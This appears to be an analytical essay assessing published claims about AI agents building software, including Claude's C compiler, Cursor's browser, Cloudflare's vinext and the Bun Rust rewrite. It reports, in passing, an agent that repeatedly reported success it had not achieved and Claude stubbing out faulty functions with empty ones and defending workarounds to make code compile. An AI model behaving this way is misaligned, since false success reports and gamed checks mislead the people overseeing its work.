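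*CCC vs GCC* attributes the slow query to inefficient use of registers, the few storage slots that a processor can read almost instantly. Claude's compiler keeps moving values to memory and back, which makes each step about four times slower, and the program's larger size might slow it by another factor of two or three. If every step takes 12 times as long, a billion steps also take 12 times as long, so the article is wrong to say that the slowdown compounds over a billion steps.

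GCC's version of SQLite can't have done a billion steps, since that would have required 21 billion a second. It must have looked values up in an index, and Claude's version must have done far more work to reach the same answer. One possible cause is a miscompilation that broke a shortcut inside SQLite but left the results correct, though *CCC vs GCC* doesn't test for this. A test that compares only outputs would not catch such a fault.

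Carlini's statement isn't true of every program. In Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Claude's compiler was 12% faster than GCC without optimisation on a program that simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer.

The broadest measurements come from Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a 2026 April Fools' article. Its commentary jokingly praises the compiler in the style of a revolutionary pamphlet, but its measurements are real. They use SPEC CPU2017, a set of large programs whose scores computer makers often publish to show what their systems can do (Chips and Cheese, 2024). Chips and Cheese used both compilers to build the eight workloads written entirely in C, then ran them on recent processor cores from Arm, AMD and Intel.

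On average, performance fell by somewhat more than 70%, so a job that took one minute would take well over three. The smallest loss was under 35%. One workload, an old version of GCC, always crashed on the Arm core and only sometimes finished on the other two cores, at about a quarter of normal speed. On a workload based on the Perl language, even the fastest of the three cores scored below SPEC's reference machine, an old Sun server running at 2.1 GHz.

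Some workloads needed more than ten times as many instructions. Running time rose by much less because modern processors carry out several instructions at once and can skip some unnecessary copying. The slowdown also depends on the processor. In a small test of memory reads, the AMD and Intel cores lost two clock cycles per read, while recent Arm cores lost six or seven.

The SPEC result is the best guide for a C programmer who wants to know how much performance they would lose by switching compilers, because it averages over eight substantial programs that nobody chose with this compiler in mind.

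Slow code is a different kind of late problem from Regehr's bugs, because anyone can measure it by timing a program. Carlini had even given one agent the job of making the compiled programs fast. *Shape of Code* found code for an optimisation that avoids calculating the same thing twice, but in a few trials the compiler's output showed no sign of it. A test for this optimisation would have to inspect the output for repeated calculations, since the program gives the right answer either way.

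### Has anybody finished the compiler?

According to Anthropic's README, Claude has since finished the assembler and linker that were missing at the announcement. Those tools probably failed on the kernel at first. In the *CCC vs GCC* test, Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, with GCC used only for the kernel's 16-bit startup code and for files already in assembly language. The linker then reported 40,784 errors because the object files contained faulty entries for two of the kernel's internal tables.

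This doesn't refute Carlini's claim that the kernel boots, because the demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker. The README lists sixteen programs, from PostgreSQL to *Doom*, that pass their tests with Claude's own tools. According to the README, the compiler can also build the kernel, but the kernel isn't on that list.

The README still offers GCC as an option for the 16-bit code, and there seems to be no public report that a later model has got this code under the 32-kilobyte limit. The agents could check in seconds exactly how far the code was from the limit, and they still failed, so better tests would not have solved every late problem. Some of these problems require a different design, and by then 100,000 lines of code depend on the existing one.

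People have continued the work in separate copies of the code. One contains Regehr's 11 repairs. Another, *lccc*, adds a proper register allocator, the part of a compiler that decides which values stay in registers. On most of the project's six small benchmarks, the programs LCCC compiles take 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as those from GCC with optimisation on. The project also lists LCCC's program as 478 times faster than GCC's at calculating a Fibonacci number, but gives its running time as 0.000 seconds, which suggests that the program skipped most of the calculation. LCCC's *Getting Started* still tells users to install GCC, because LCCC needs the same two headers that caused "Hello world" to fail in February.

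Nobody has finished the compiler, but that is only weak evidence that today's agents couldn't. GCC and Clang are free and much better, so there is little reason to pay for the work. Newer projects also stop at a similar point, though. *Ginux* describes an operating-system kernel that one coding agent wrote in eleven days under human direction. The kernel can start the software of Rocky Linux 10, a full Linux system, but it supports little hardware and only some Linux programs, and Kurtzer calls it a research prototype. Eleven days is too short to tell whether the agent would have got stuck on the rest.

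## How do the choice of task and the wording of an announcement inflate a claim?

Carlini listed the C compiler's main limitations in the announcement, and outsiders could find others because Anthropic released the code. Readers of most announcements have less information. They hear about a project only after a developer has chosen the task, seen the outcome and decided it was worth publishing.

A developer whose agents have a 20% chance of success at each of ten large projects has an 89% chance of at least one success to publish. If another developer's agents have an 80% chance at each, at least one success is almost certain. The better agents are therefore only 1.12 times as likely to produce a publishable success, so a published success hardly helps a reader tell the two apart. If each developer had named a single project in advance and promised to report the outcome, the better agents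 would have been four times as likely to succeed. Developers who can guess which tasks suit their agents need even fewer attempts to get a success.

### What happened with the Erdős problems?

Such attempts are unusually well documented in mathematics because Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks each one as open or solved.

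In October 2025, a mathematician named Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the open problems, and ChatGPT pointed to a paper that had already solved it. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more, according to Scientific American. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Sellke announced GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

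On Bloom's site, an "open" problem is only one for which Bloom doesn't know of a paper with a solution. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that the post soon disappeared. Sellke's wording had been accurate, but Weil changed two or three words and made a useful literature search sound like a mathematical breakthrough.

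On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, announced that he and a friend had used AI to solve Erdős Problem 333. A few hours later, another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes. The mistake was easy to make, and Barreto admitted it. By 4 January, the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

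Even genuine solutions can mislead when nobody reports the failures. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that people who fail to solve an open problem with an AI tool have little reason to report it. A new database of both successes and failures, which Tao praised, put the true success rate on Erdős problems at one or two percent. With more than 600 problems open, even that rate would produce roughly 6 to 12 solutions, enough for a steady supply of announcements. The solved problems were also mostly easy. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, the most likely reason a problem has stayed open for decades may be that nobody seriously tried it.

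Some research groups have since published how many problems they attempted:

| Attempt in 2026 | Attempted | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 conjectures | 4, plus 9 old solutions found | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 hard conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, four other models | The same 68 | 0 | 0% |

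The rates are not comparable, because Bloom chose the problems in the last two rows for their interest and difficulty. DeepMind's researchers described the result in the second row as resolving 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, but some of the nine statements were parts or variants of a single problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, trace the nine statements to seven problems. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of them, whether it resolved a fifth depends on how one reads the word "density", and two remain open.

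Failures also raise the cost of each solution. GPT-6 Astra could spend up to $300 on each conjecture, so counting the failed attempts, its two solutions may have cost as much as $20,400 in total, or $10,200 each. Someone who saw only the successful runs would put the cost at $300 or less per solution.

The solutions are still real, and AI has since solved problems far more famous than most of those on Bloom's list. But to predict how AI would do on the next problem, a reader needs to know how many attempts were made.

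### Did Cursor's browser work?

Lin wrote in January 2026 that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week "building a web browser from scratch", producing over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. The article had a video and a link to the code but no instructions for running it. On X, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described a from-scratch rendering engine (the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what the user sees) with its own software for running JavaScript, though he added that the browser "kind of works". The Register's *Cursor is better at marketing than coding* contrasts his claims with Lin's more cautious article. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Truell's post drew over 6 million views, and its own headline includes the phrase "with no human help".

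Two days after Lin's post, a programmer tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reports finding no commit among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. Cursor had merged recent changes even though the automatic tests were failing. The programmer proposed that anything claimed to be a browser should at least compile and display a trivial web page.

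Lin answered the critics on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as wilsonzlin. He described the repository as a live research project that the harness sometimes left incomplete. By then he had added a newer version that fixed the build.

The errors came partly from Cursor's decision to let agents commit small mistakes and rely on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that when every commit had to be perfect, one typo could halt the whole system, because many agents would rush to fix it and get in one another's way. With new errors always arriving, nearly every version can be broken even if no single error lasts long. At their peak, the agents made about 1,000 commits an hour, or 100 every six minutes, so the failure of the last 100 to compile is poor evidence that the browser had never compiled. But Lin also concludes that such a system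 needs a final round of fixes before release, and Cursor had published the code without one.

It isn't clear who made those fixes. One commenter asked whether they came from an agent working alone, an agent following instructions, or a person. Another found that Cursor's agent was involved in at least one, but the commits carried several different user names. This matters for a claim about autonomy because the fixes turned code that outsiders couldn't run into a program they could try.

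The new version of the browser ran when Willison followed the added instructions on a Mac. Google's home page looked mostly right, but the buttons lacked their usual styling and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, though a closing quotation mark appeared too many times. He called the results very impressive and was surprised to see something this capable so soon. In a demonstration a few days later, Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page were usable but slow, and JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled it while other agents worked on the engine.

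So the browser met the minimum that embedding-shapes had proposed, but only after outsiders had complained.

### What did "from scratch" mean?

Critics soon noticed that the browser used code from Servo, an existing open-source browser engine, and some concluded that the agents had merely glued other people's work together. A commenter who had looked at how the project used this code disagreed. Together with Lin's replies and his interview with Willison, that comment allows a comparison with Truell's description:

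| Part that Truell listed | What the project contained |
|---|---|
| HTML parsing | Servo's code for splitting a page into tags and text |
| CSS cascade (deciding which style rules apply) | The agents' own code, with Servo's for matching rules to parts of the page |
| Layout | The agents' own code for text, blocks and tables; a library called Taffy for two newer layout methods |
| Text shaping | The HarfBuzz library, with the agents' own code around it |
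| Paint | The Skia graphics library, with the agents' own code around it |
| Custom JavaScript engine | Unfinished work that started from Lin's own earlier parser; an agent also brought in the QuickJS engine as a stopgap |

"From scratch" was therefore wrong for several important parts, but the agents had written a great deal themselves. Lin conceded that the agents should have built some of these components. He proposed that a browser still counts as from scratch if it uses only libraries that other major browsers also use, such as HarfBuzz and Skia. That definition is reasonable, but he proposed it after the announcement. Lin blames the instructions, which did not specify which libraries the agents could use. He reports that an explicit list of banned libraries solved the problem in a later run.

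In a reply to wilsonzlin, Gregory Terzian, a browser engineer who works on Servo, agreed that the agents hadn't just wired libraries together or copied an existing browser. But Terzian thought they had produced "a uniquely bad design" that could never grow into a real engine. Terzian's example was a rendering loop that didn't follow the web standards, even though the agents had copies of them. This objection would still apply if the agents had written more original code, although the "from scratch" claim would then be more accurate.

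### How much human help did it take, and what did it cost?

Lin told Willison that people could stop a run once it had started but could not steer it. The longest run lasted about a week. This supports the claim of no human help for the run itself, but that run came at the end of a long series of attempts. Lin's first attempt, with a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5, failed because the agent lost track of its work and repeatedly reported success. Several ways of organising a team of agents then failed too. Cursor's researchers also changed the instructions as they went because, Lin said, they "wanted to see success" in their projects.

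Lin is open about all this, and it is a normal way to do research. But selection can inflate a result even when there is only one task. People watched the harness fail at building a browser, adjusted it and tried again, so its eventual success is weaker evidence of how it would do on a new project.

Neither of Lin's articles gives a cost. He mentions trillions of tokens, and The Register's column quoted an AI chatbot's estimate of 10 to 20 trillion, worth several million dollars at list prices. A screenshot in Willison's interview suggests a lower figure. It shows that one harness with about 120 active agents had taken in 12.9 billion tokens in 46 hours. At that rate, 2,000 agents, the approximate peak, would take in about 0.8 trillion in a week. That session may not have been typical, and Lin's figure may include earlier runs, so outsiders can't reliably estimate what the browser cost.

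### What do lines of code and hours of running measure?

The figure of a million lines of code measures how much the agents wrote. If an agent duplicates an existing function, the count rises as much as it would for a new feature, and the program becomes harder to maintain. Oliver Medhurst, a software engineer formerly at Mozilla, calls the browser "incredibly bloated" in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. Servo and Ladybird, another independent browser, do much more with about a million lines each.

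Commit counts have the same weakness, since they rise by two when one agent makes a mistake and another corrects it. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports that three engineers directing agents produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged changes in five months. Those figures show that the team produced a lot of code quickly, but they don't measure the quality of the software.

Running time is also weak evidence of autonomy. Two thousand agents running for a week add up to about 38 years of agent time. Two hundred agents would need ten weeks to do the same work, and the longer run would sound more impressive even though the browser would be no better. An agent that repeats the same steps without progress also runs longer than one that finishes.

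To make the point, embedding-shapes, who wrote the critical post, then built a browser with a single Codex agent running GPT-5.2. In three days they wrote about 20,000 lines of Rust without outside Rust libraries, though the browser relies on the operating system to draw text and images. It cost about €19 of a monthly subscription, according to embedding-shapes's comments, which the site frontpage reproduces. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) opened his blog in it and found everything in the right place except for one missing image. He had thought the task needed a complex harness and millions of lines of code. When another forum user, Imustaskforhelp, asked whether large swarms of agents had any use, Willison said he was still waiting for a compelling example.

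Another user tried the small browser on other websites without JavaScript and found the display chaotic, with links that were only sometimes blue or underlined. Its aim was also much narrower than that of Cursor's browser, which was meant to run JavaScript eventually. Because a programmer directed the agent throughout, the project isn't evidence that agents can build a browser alone. It does show that displaying a page doesn't require 1.6 million lines of code, Willison's figure for Cursor's project.

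The author had also put the web standards in the project's folder, but the agent apparently never opened them. It may have learned enough about browsers in training. If so, the published specification helped mainly because so much public text and code is based on it.

A third browser project, from the autumn of 2026, started by defining success better. In *AI is building me a web browser*, Rašić (2026) describes giving Claude a list of websites that had to work, including the BBC, Wikipedia and Hacker News. Claude could use general-purpose libraries but had to write all browser-specific code itself and record every source it drew on. Rašić made no technical decisions and has never read the code.

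After seven weeks, Rašić was using the browser to read ordinary websites. To check its work, Claude runs tests in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and copies the behaviour it sees. On the BBC's page, all 2,745 elements are within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. The browser has its own JavaScript engine but still struggles with complex web applications.

| | Cursor's browser | embedding-shapes' browser | Rašić's browser |
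|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Agents | About 2,000 at the peak | One | One feature at a time, with helpers |
| Human role | Set up and adjusted the harness between runs | Directed the agent throughout | Chose the websites and changed how the agents worked |
| Running time | About a week for the longest run | Three days | Seven weeks |
| Lines of code | About 1.6 million | About 20,000 | About 400,000, plus 500,000 of tests |
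| Cost | Not published | About €19 of a subscription | Spare subscription capacity, worth $7,000 to $10,000 at API prices |

Rašić calls the project completely autonomous, which is slightly too strong. In the first few days, Claude ran many agents in parallel, and they spent so much time resolving conflicts that the project seemed about to collapse. Rašić told Claude to work on one feature at a time, and the project has gone smoothly since. As with Carlini's GCC comparison, a person noticed that the division of work had failed and changed it.

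Agents can also learn to handle a fixed list of websites without learning much else. Rašić partly guards against this by opening random links in the browser, but doesn't say how many display properly. Even so, other people can check the claim "I can read these sites", unlike "meaningful progress", the phrase in Lin's first post.

### What did Cloudflare's 94% leave out?

Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, owned by Vercel. In February 2026, Cloudflare, which hosts websites, announced that one engineering manager and Claude had rebuilt Next.js in a week for about $1,100 in tokens. The new version, vinext, covered 94% of the Next.js API surface, meaning the functions and settings that a website's code can use.

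In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner is unusually frank about why the task suited AI. Next.js has extensive documentation, and the training data includes years of tutorials and questions about it. Its developers had written thousands of tests, many of which Faulkner's team copied. An existing tool, Vite, already did much of the difficult work. Faulkner thinks the project would have gone much less well if any one of these had been missing, or with an earlier model. He also corrected Claude regularly and made the decisions about architecture and priorities.

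The $1,100 paid for the last step in a long process. It doesn't include Faulkner's salary, and it would have bought far less if other people hadn't already written Vite and the tests.

Vite also explains much of another headline figure, that vinext builds websites "up to 4x faster". On the one test site that Cloudflare used, vinext built 1.6 times as fast as Next.js when it used Vite 7 and 4.4 times as fast when it used Vite 8. Upgrading from Vite 7 to Vite 8 therefore made more difference than switching from Next.js to vinext with Vite 7. Faulkner does warn that the benchmarks are only a rough guide.

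The 94% is a share of features, and a feature can be present without being safe to use. Within days, Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) reported that the company's AI tool had produced 45 findings in a security check. A researcher confirmed 24 of them by hand and rated four as critical.

One of the worst flaws in vinext could give a visitor somebody else's login. A web server handles many requests at once and has to keep each visitor's data separate. On Cloudflare's own platform, vinext couldn't use its normal method for this and put everyone's data in one shared place. If one request paused while another arrived, the second visitor's data replaced the first's. The tests missed the flaw because they sent only one request at a time.

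Another flaw came from a rule that Hacktron couldn't find in the Next.js documentation. When a request carries login details, Next.js doesn't save the response for other users. Hacktron thinks the rule grew out of problems on live websites. Claude had no test for it either, so vinext could save one user's profile and send it to the next person who made the same request. Vinext also skipped a site's login checks for addresses beginning with "/api", where Next.js applies them by default.

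These flaws were in basic functions that presumably counted towards the 94%. People learned to make Next.js safe partly by running it for years, and the agents could copy only the lessons that had made it into the documentation, the tests or the training data.

Hacktron sells security checks, so it has an interest in finding problems, but it says first versions written by people are just as fragile. Vercel's chief executive, who posts on X as rauchg, reported seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, but Cloudflare began fixing the faults, which suggests they were real.

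In Cloudflare's announcement, Faulkner warned that vinext was experimental, less than a week old and untested with heavy traffic. But he also called it a drop-in replacement and said that customers were already using it in production, including the team behind a beta version of CIO.gov, a US government site. A reader who took this as a reason to use vinext in production could have exposed users' accounts.

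Work on vinext continued after the announcement, and its separate codebase has some advantages. When researchers disclosed a new set of Next.js vulnerabilities in May 2026, none affected the latest release of vinext, according to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026).

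## Do AI rewrites that went into daily use prove more?

Nobody depended on Claude's C compiler or Cursor's browser, so their faults did little harm. Later in 2026, several companies used agents to rewrite programs that people already relied on, then replaced the old versions with the new ones.

### What do an old program and real users add?

A rewrite has the clearest known end point of any large software task, because the new program should do whatever the old one does. The old program shows what the new one should do and provides outputs to check it against. MirrorCode's agents could only run the original, but agents rewriting a company's own software can also read its code.

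Old code also preserves decisions that nobody wrote down elsewhere. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* calls the codebase the most faithful specification of a product, since it is what users and engineers deal with every day. Cloudflare's version of Next.js missed a safety rule that was in neither the documentation nor the tests. An agent translating the code line by line would probably have copied the rule without knowing why it was there, along with the old bugs.

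Once an AI rewrite goes into daily use, users test it in ways its developers didn't plan. A test suite can easily miss a fault that affects one session in 100,000, but a program with a million sessions a day hits it about ten times daily. Users also run the program behind company VPNs, on old versions of Windows and on projects far larger than anything in a test suite. But they report only the faults they notice, and they may not notice a security hole. By the time a program has been in use for months, people and agents have also repaired it many times, so its reliability is evidence about their joint work and not about the agents alone.

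### How did agents rewrite Bun?

Bun, a JavaScript toolkit written in Zig, kept having memory bugs. In Zig, programmers must release memory themselves when the program has finished with it. Forgetting to do so causes a leak, and releasing the same memory twice may cause a crash. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that would use memory after releasing it. Sumner, Bun's creator, had ruled out a rewrite by hand because it would occupy a small team for a year, during which users would get no fixes.

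Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic therefore had a commercial interest in a success story, but also a strong reason not to break a program that Claude Code needs.

Sumner chose to translate all the code at once and to keep the existing architecture. The work went as follows:

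1. **Guide.** Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. According to Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, it ran to 600 lines and included bans on certain libraries. Agents also worked out how long the program needs each piece of data, and listed the answers for other agents to consult.
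2. **Trial.** Agents translated three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections.
3. **Translation.** As many as 64 agents did the same for the remaining files, at up to 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked yet.
4. **Compiler errors.** The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The harness sorted them by component and shared them out among the agents.
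5. **Tests.** Agents repaired the program until it passed Bun's whole test suite on six combinations of operating system and processor. On Debian Linux alone, this meant 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million separate checks.

The reviewers were also Claude, but they worked in separate sessions and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code set a library to close a connection later, then freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have kept using that memory and then freed it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer that had seen only the change, not the writer's reasoning, found the bug.

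### What did Sumner do by hand?

For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents' output. When something went wrong, he had Claude change the process that produced the code rather than correcting the code line by line. Two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began running git commands that disrupted one another's work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies.

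Later, when told to get everything to compile, Claude replaced faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

Before merging the new code into the main version of Bun, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any. He also tried commands himself and read much of the Rust alongside the original Zig. This run had many interventions, as defined for the other projects, and they were made by the person who wrote the first version of Bun.

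The AI use before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, so the AI use comes to about $55,000 per engineer-year replaced. These costs leave out his own time, the years of work on the tests, and everything after the merge.

### Why do reports of the rewrite give different numbers?

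Early reports counted the work before it was finished, and later ones measured different things. Node.js Tech Stack's *Bun v1.3.14 Released*, from May, gave 960,000 lines of Rust and a duration of six days. Most of the figures are compatible:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 535,496 lines | The original Zig, without comments |
| 960,000 lines | The Rust just before the merge, in an early report |
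| 1,009,272 lines | Lines added by the merged change |
| About 780,000 lines | Bun's Rust code when Sumner wrote his account in July |
| 6,502 commits | Changes on the rewrite's branch, excluding merges |
| 6,778 commits | Probably the same branch, including merges |
| Six days | 5 to 11 May, before the work was complete |
| 11 days | 3 May to the merge on 14 May |

Sumner doesn't explain the drop from about a million lines to 780,000. Comments, files in other languages and later cleaning up could all contribute.

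The 11 days also leave out the time between the merge and a finished release. By Gergely's breakdown, the agents translated the files in about two days and spent most of the remaining time getting the result to compile and pass its tests. Sumner then merged it but wasn't confident enough to release it. The first stable version, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, though the team also spent those weeks adding features and fixing other bugs. The 11 days cover only the part of the project that the test suite could measure.

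### Who has been using the new version?

Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June 2026. Its typical start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, and Sumner reports that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) inspected the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet had a stable release, along with the names of 563 Rust source files. He concluded that the rewrite was running on millions of devices.

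The Rust version of Bun also has an outside user, Prisma, whose hosting service pauses customers' programs when they are idle. After a pause, the old Bun still counted dead database connections as live, so new queries could wait forever. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled the company's failure cases "perfectly", and Prisma launched a public beta on it. A strictly faithful translation would have kept the connection fault, so changes other than the translation probably deserve some of the credit.

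Rust's role in fixing the memory leaks is easier to see. In one test, the Zig version had used 6,745 megabytes after building the same project 2,000 times, while the Rust version levelled off at about 609. Sumner says the team had tried to fix the leaks in Zig but wasn't confident enough in the result to merge it.

In its announcement of the full release, Bun reports that Claude Code's typical processor use in production fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. But the team had also changed how Bun allocates memory and when it clears out unused data, so the drop can't all be credited to the agents' translation.

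### What broke?

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" always runs the code inside it, whereas Rust's "debug_assert!" runs it in debug builds but not in release builds. One such line also did necessary work, so in release builds some web pages stopped updating when a developer edited them, while the debug builds that programmers use for testing still worked.

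Another regression came from a placeholder that was never replaced. An agent had entered 64 where the Zig program normally used 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right number. The lower value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. The same change also exposed an old mistake in the Zig code that the agents had copied.

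More regressions appeared after the full release. Bun 1.4.1, released on 4 September, fixed 202 issues, and the team labelled 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, some network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less stopped too early, and on macOS Bun could no longer find certain addresses on company VPNs. The labels don't show whether a fault came from the translation or from the many features released with it. Ordinary development also causes regressions. Bun 1.4.2 came out a day later to fix two that 1.4.1 had introduced.

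All this is a good record for software of this size, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the agents' work. To calculate one, the team would have to trace each regression to the change that caused it and compare the total with earlier releases. Sumner says the team has meanwhile added 11 rounds of security review by an Anthropic tool and continuous random testing of the code that reads files and other text. After 100 billion runs, this testing had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

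### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley created Zig, so he also has an interest in how people judge the rewrite, and his response, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), includes personal criticism of Sumner. He still concedes the main achievement, which he hadn't thought the technology could manage, and then raises several technical objections.

He asks how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version could be good enough to justify accepting a million lines of "unreviewed" Rust. Sumner needed to show only that the new version would break little that had worked. The tests are much better evidence of that than of the Rust version having no bugs, a claim against which the objection would be decisive. They were still incomplete evidence, as the file-name limit shows. "Unreviewed" is too strong, since Claude reviewed every line and Sumner read many of them, but no person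 read the whole change before it was merged.

Rust's compiler provided a check that the old version lacked. The check is only partial because about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler permits operations whose safety it can't verify. Many of these blocks connect Bun to C and C++ libraries.

Kelley's other objections concern the claim that Bun is better in Rust:

- **Speed.** Sumner attributes a gain of 2% to 5% to optimising Rust and C++ code together when the program is linked. Kelley answers that Zig has supported this for as long as Bun has existed.
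- **Size.** Kelley says that the smaller program files came from engineering work the team could have done in Zig. Sumner partly agrees, since he blames much of the old size on overuse of a Zig feature that runs code during compilation. In the full release, the macOS files were actually about a megabyte larger than before.
- **Random testing.** Sumner says the team was already testing the Zig version this way around the clock. Kelley says that Bun's staff told his team they weren't doing it at all. Neither offers evidence that would settle the matter.
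- **Compilation time.** Zig's own compiler, at about 600,000 lines, builds from scratch in 16 seconds and takes 90 milliseconds after each later edit. Kelley asks for the equivalent figures for Bun in Rust, which Sumner's account leaves out.

Sumner doesn't seem to have replied publicly. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends him, arguing that he followed a careful engineering procedure, with a guide, a trial, reviewers and tests on every platform. That answers the charge of carelessness well, but it doesn't supply the missing measurements.

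Most of these objections are about whether Rust was the better choice, which matters less for judging the agents, because they could have translated Bun well even if the team should have stayed with Zig. A fair comparison of the two choices would have required a second project to repair the Zig version with the same model and the same $165,000.

### How does GitHub's rebuild compare?

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) puts the result at 800,000 lines of production code and says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

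GitHub replaced the old code gradually, an approach Sumner had rejected for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and went in as 128 separate changes with human review, while GitHub continued to publish new versions. An interface called N-API let the remaining TypeScript call the new Rust code, so the two could run as one program. If a program breaks after one part changes, people know where to look first, and Carlini gained a similar advantage by mixing files from GCC and Claude's compiler.

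| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Rust code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Method | Everything at once | One part at a time |
| Duration | 11 days to the merge, then 14 weeks to a stable release | About 14.5 weeks, with releases throughout |
| AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| People | One engineer supervising until the merge | One main engineer, with a team behind |

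The two projects took about the same time to reach ordinary users. Bun's agents produced a complete program far sooner, but most users had to wait until the team trusted it.

Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, questions headlines that credited the project to one engineer and $120,000. That sum covers only the AI use, and the reviewers' time could easily be a large part of the true cost. The 128 changes average more than 6,000 lines each. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read them all. Either the reviewers read selectively or they did a great deal of work that the headline figure leaves out.

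Microsoft has since described another case, in which it moved Copilot Cowork's runtime from Python to Rust while the product was live (Jaloza, 2026, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*). Because separate teams have now done this, it is less likely that Bun was a fluke. But all three companies sell AI coding tools, and a company that abandoned such a rewrite would have little reason to announce it.

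### Which decisions had people already made?

Compared with a showcase built from scratch, these projects are much better evidence that agents can work on software with existing users, and that the results can hold up under conditions their developers didn't choose. They are weaker evidence that agents can decide what to build, because the old program already defined that.

Sumner spent a year writing the first version of Bun. He had to decide that one tool should run programs, install packages and run tests, and find out whether anyone wanted it. The agents that rewrote Bun started with both questions settled. They also inherited the architecture, since Sumner wanted Rust that looked like a direct translation of the Zig. Lattner could criticise the design of the C compiler because the agents that wrote it had largely chosen that design, but Bun's new code is little evidence of how well agents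 design a large program.

Paul Dix, a software developer whom Willison quotes, thinks the objection that the agents had an oracle understates the achievement. He believes AI can produce and refine highly complex software whenever people can build a way to verify it and give proper direction. He may well be right, but people still have to provide the verification and the direction. Gergely's conditions for repeating Bun's success include an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite.

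Companies without such a suite could have agents record what an old program does and turn the recordings into tests. Many businesses want to replace ageing software, so the method could be valuable even if agents never learn to choose a product's features. But the recordings would cover only situations that somebody thought to record or users happened to create.

Unlike a rewrite, a new feature has no old version to copy. Bun 1.4.1, for example, lets developers install packages offline, and its web server now supports HTTP/2, a newer version of the protocol that carries web pages. HTTP/2 has a published standard, but the team still had to decide whether users needed either feature more than another round of bug fixes. An account of how the team made that choice, as detailed as Sumner's account of the rewrite, would be better evidence of how much of a software project agents can take over.

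## How do agents do on tasks that were not chosen to suit them?

Most software work is much smaller than rewriting Bun. Somebody changes a few lines of a program that other people maintain, and those people decide whether to accept the change. They may reject it even if it passes whatever automatic tests come with the task.

### Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

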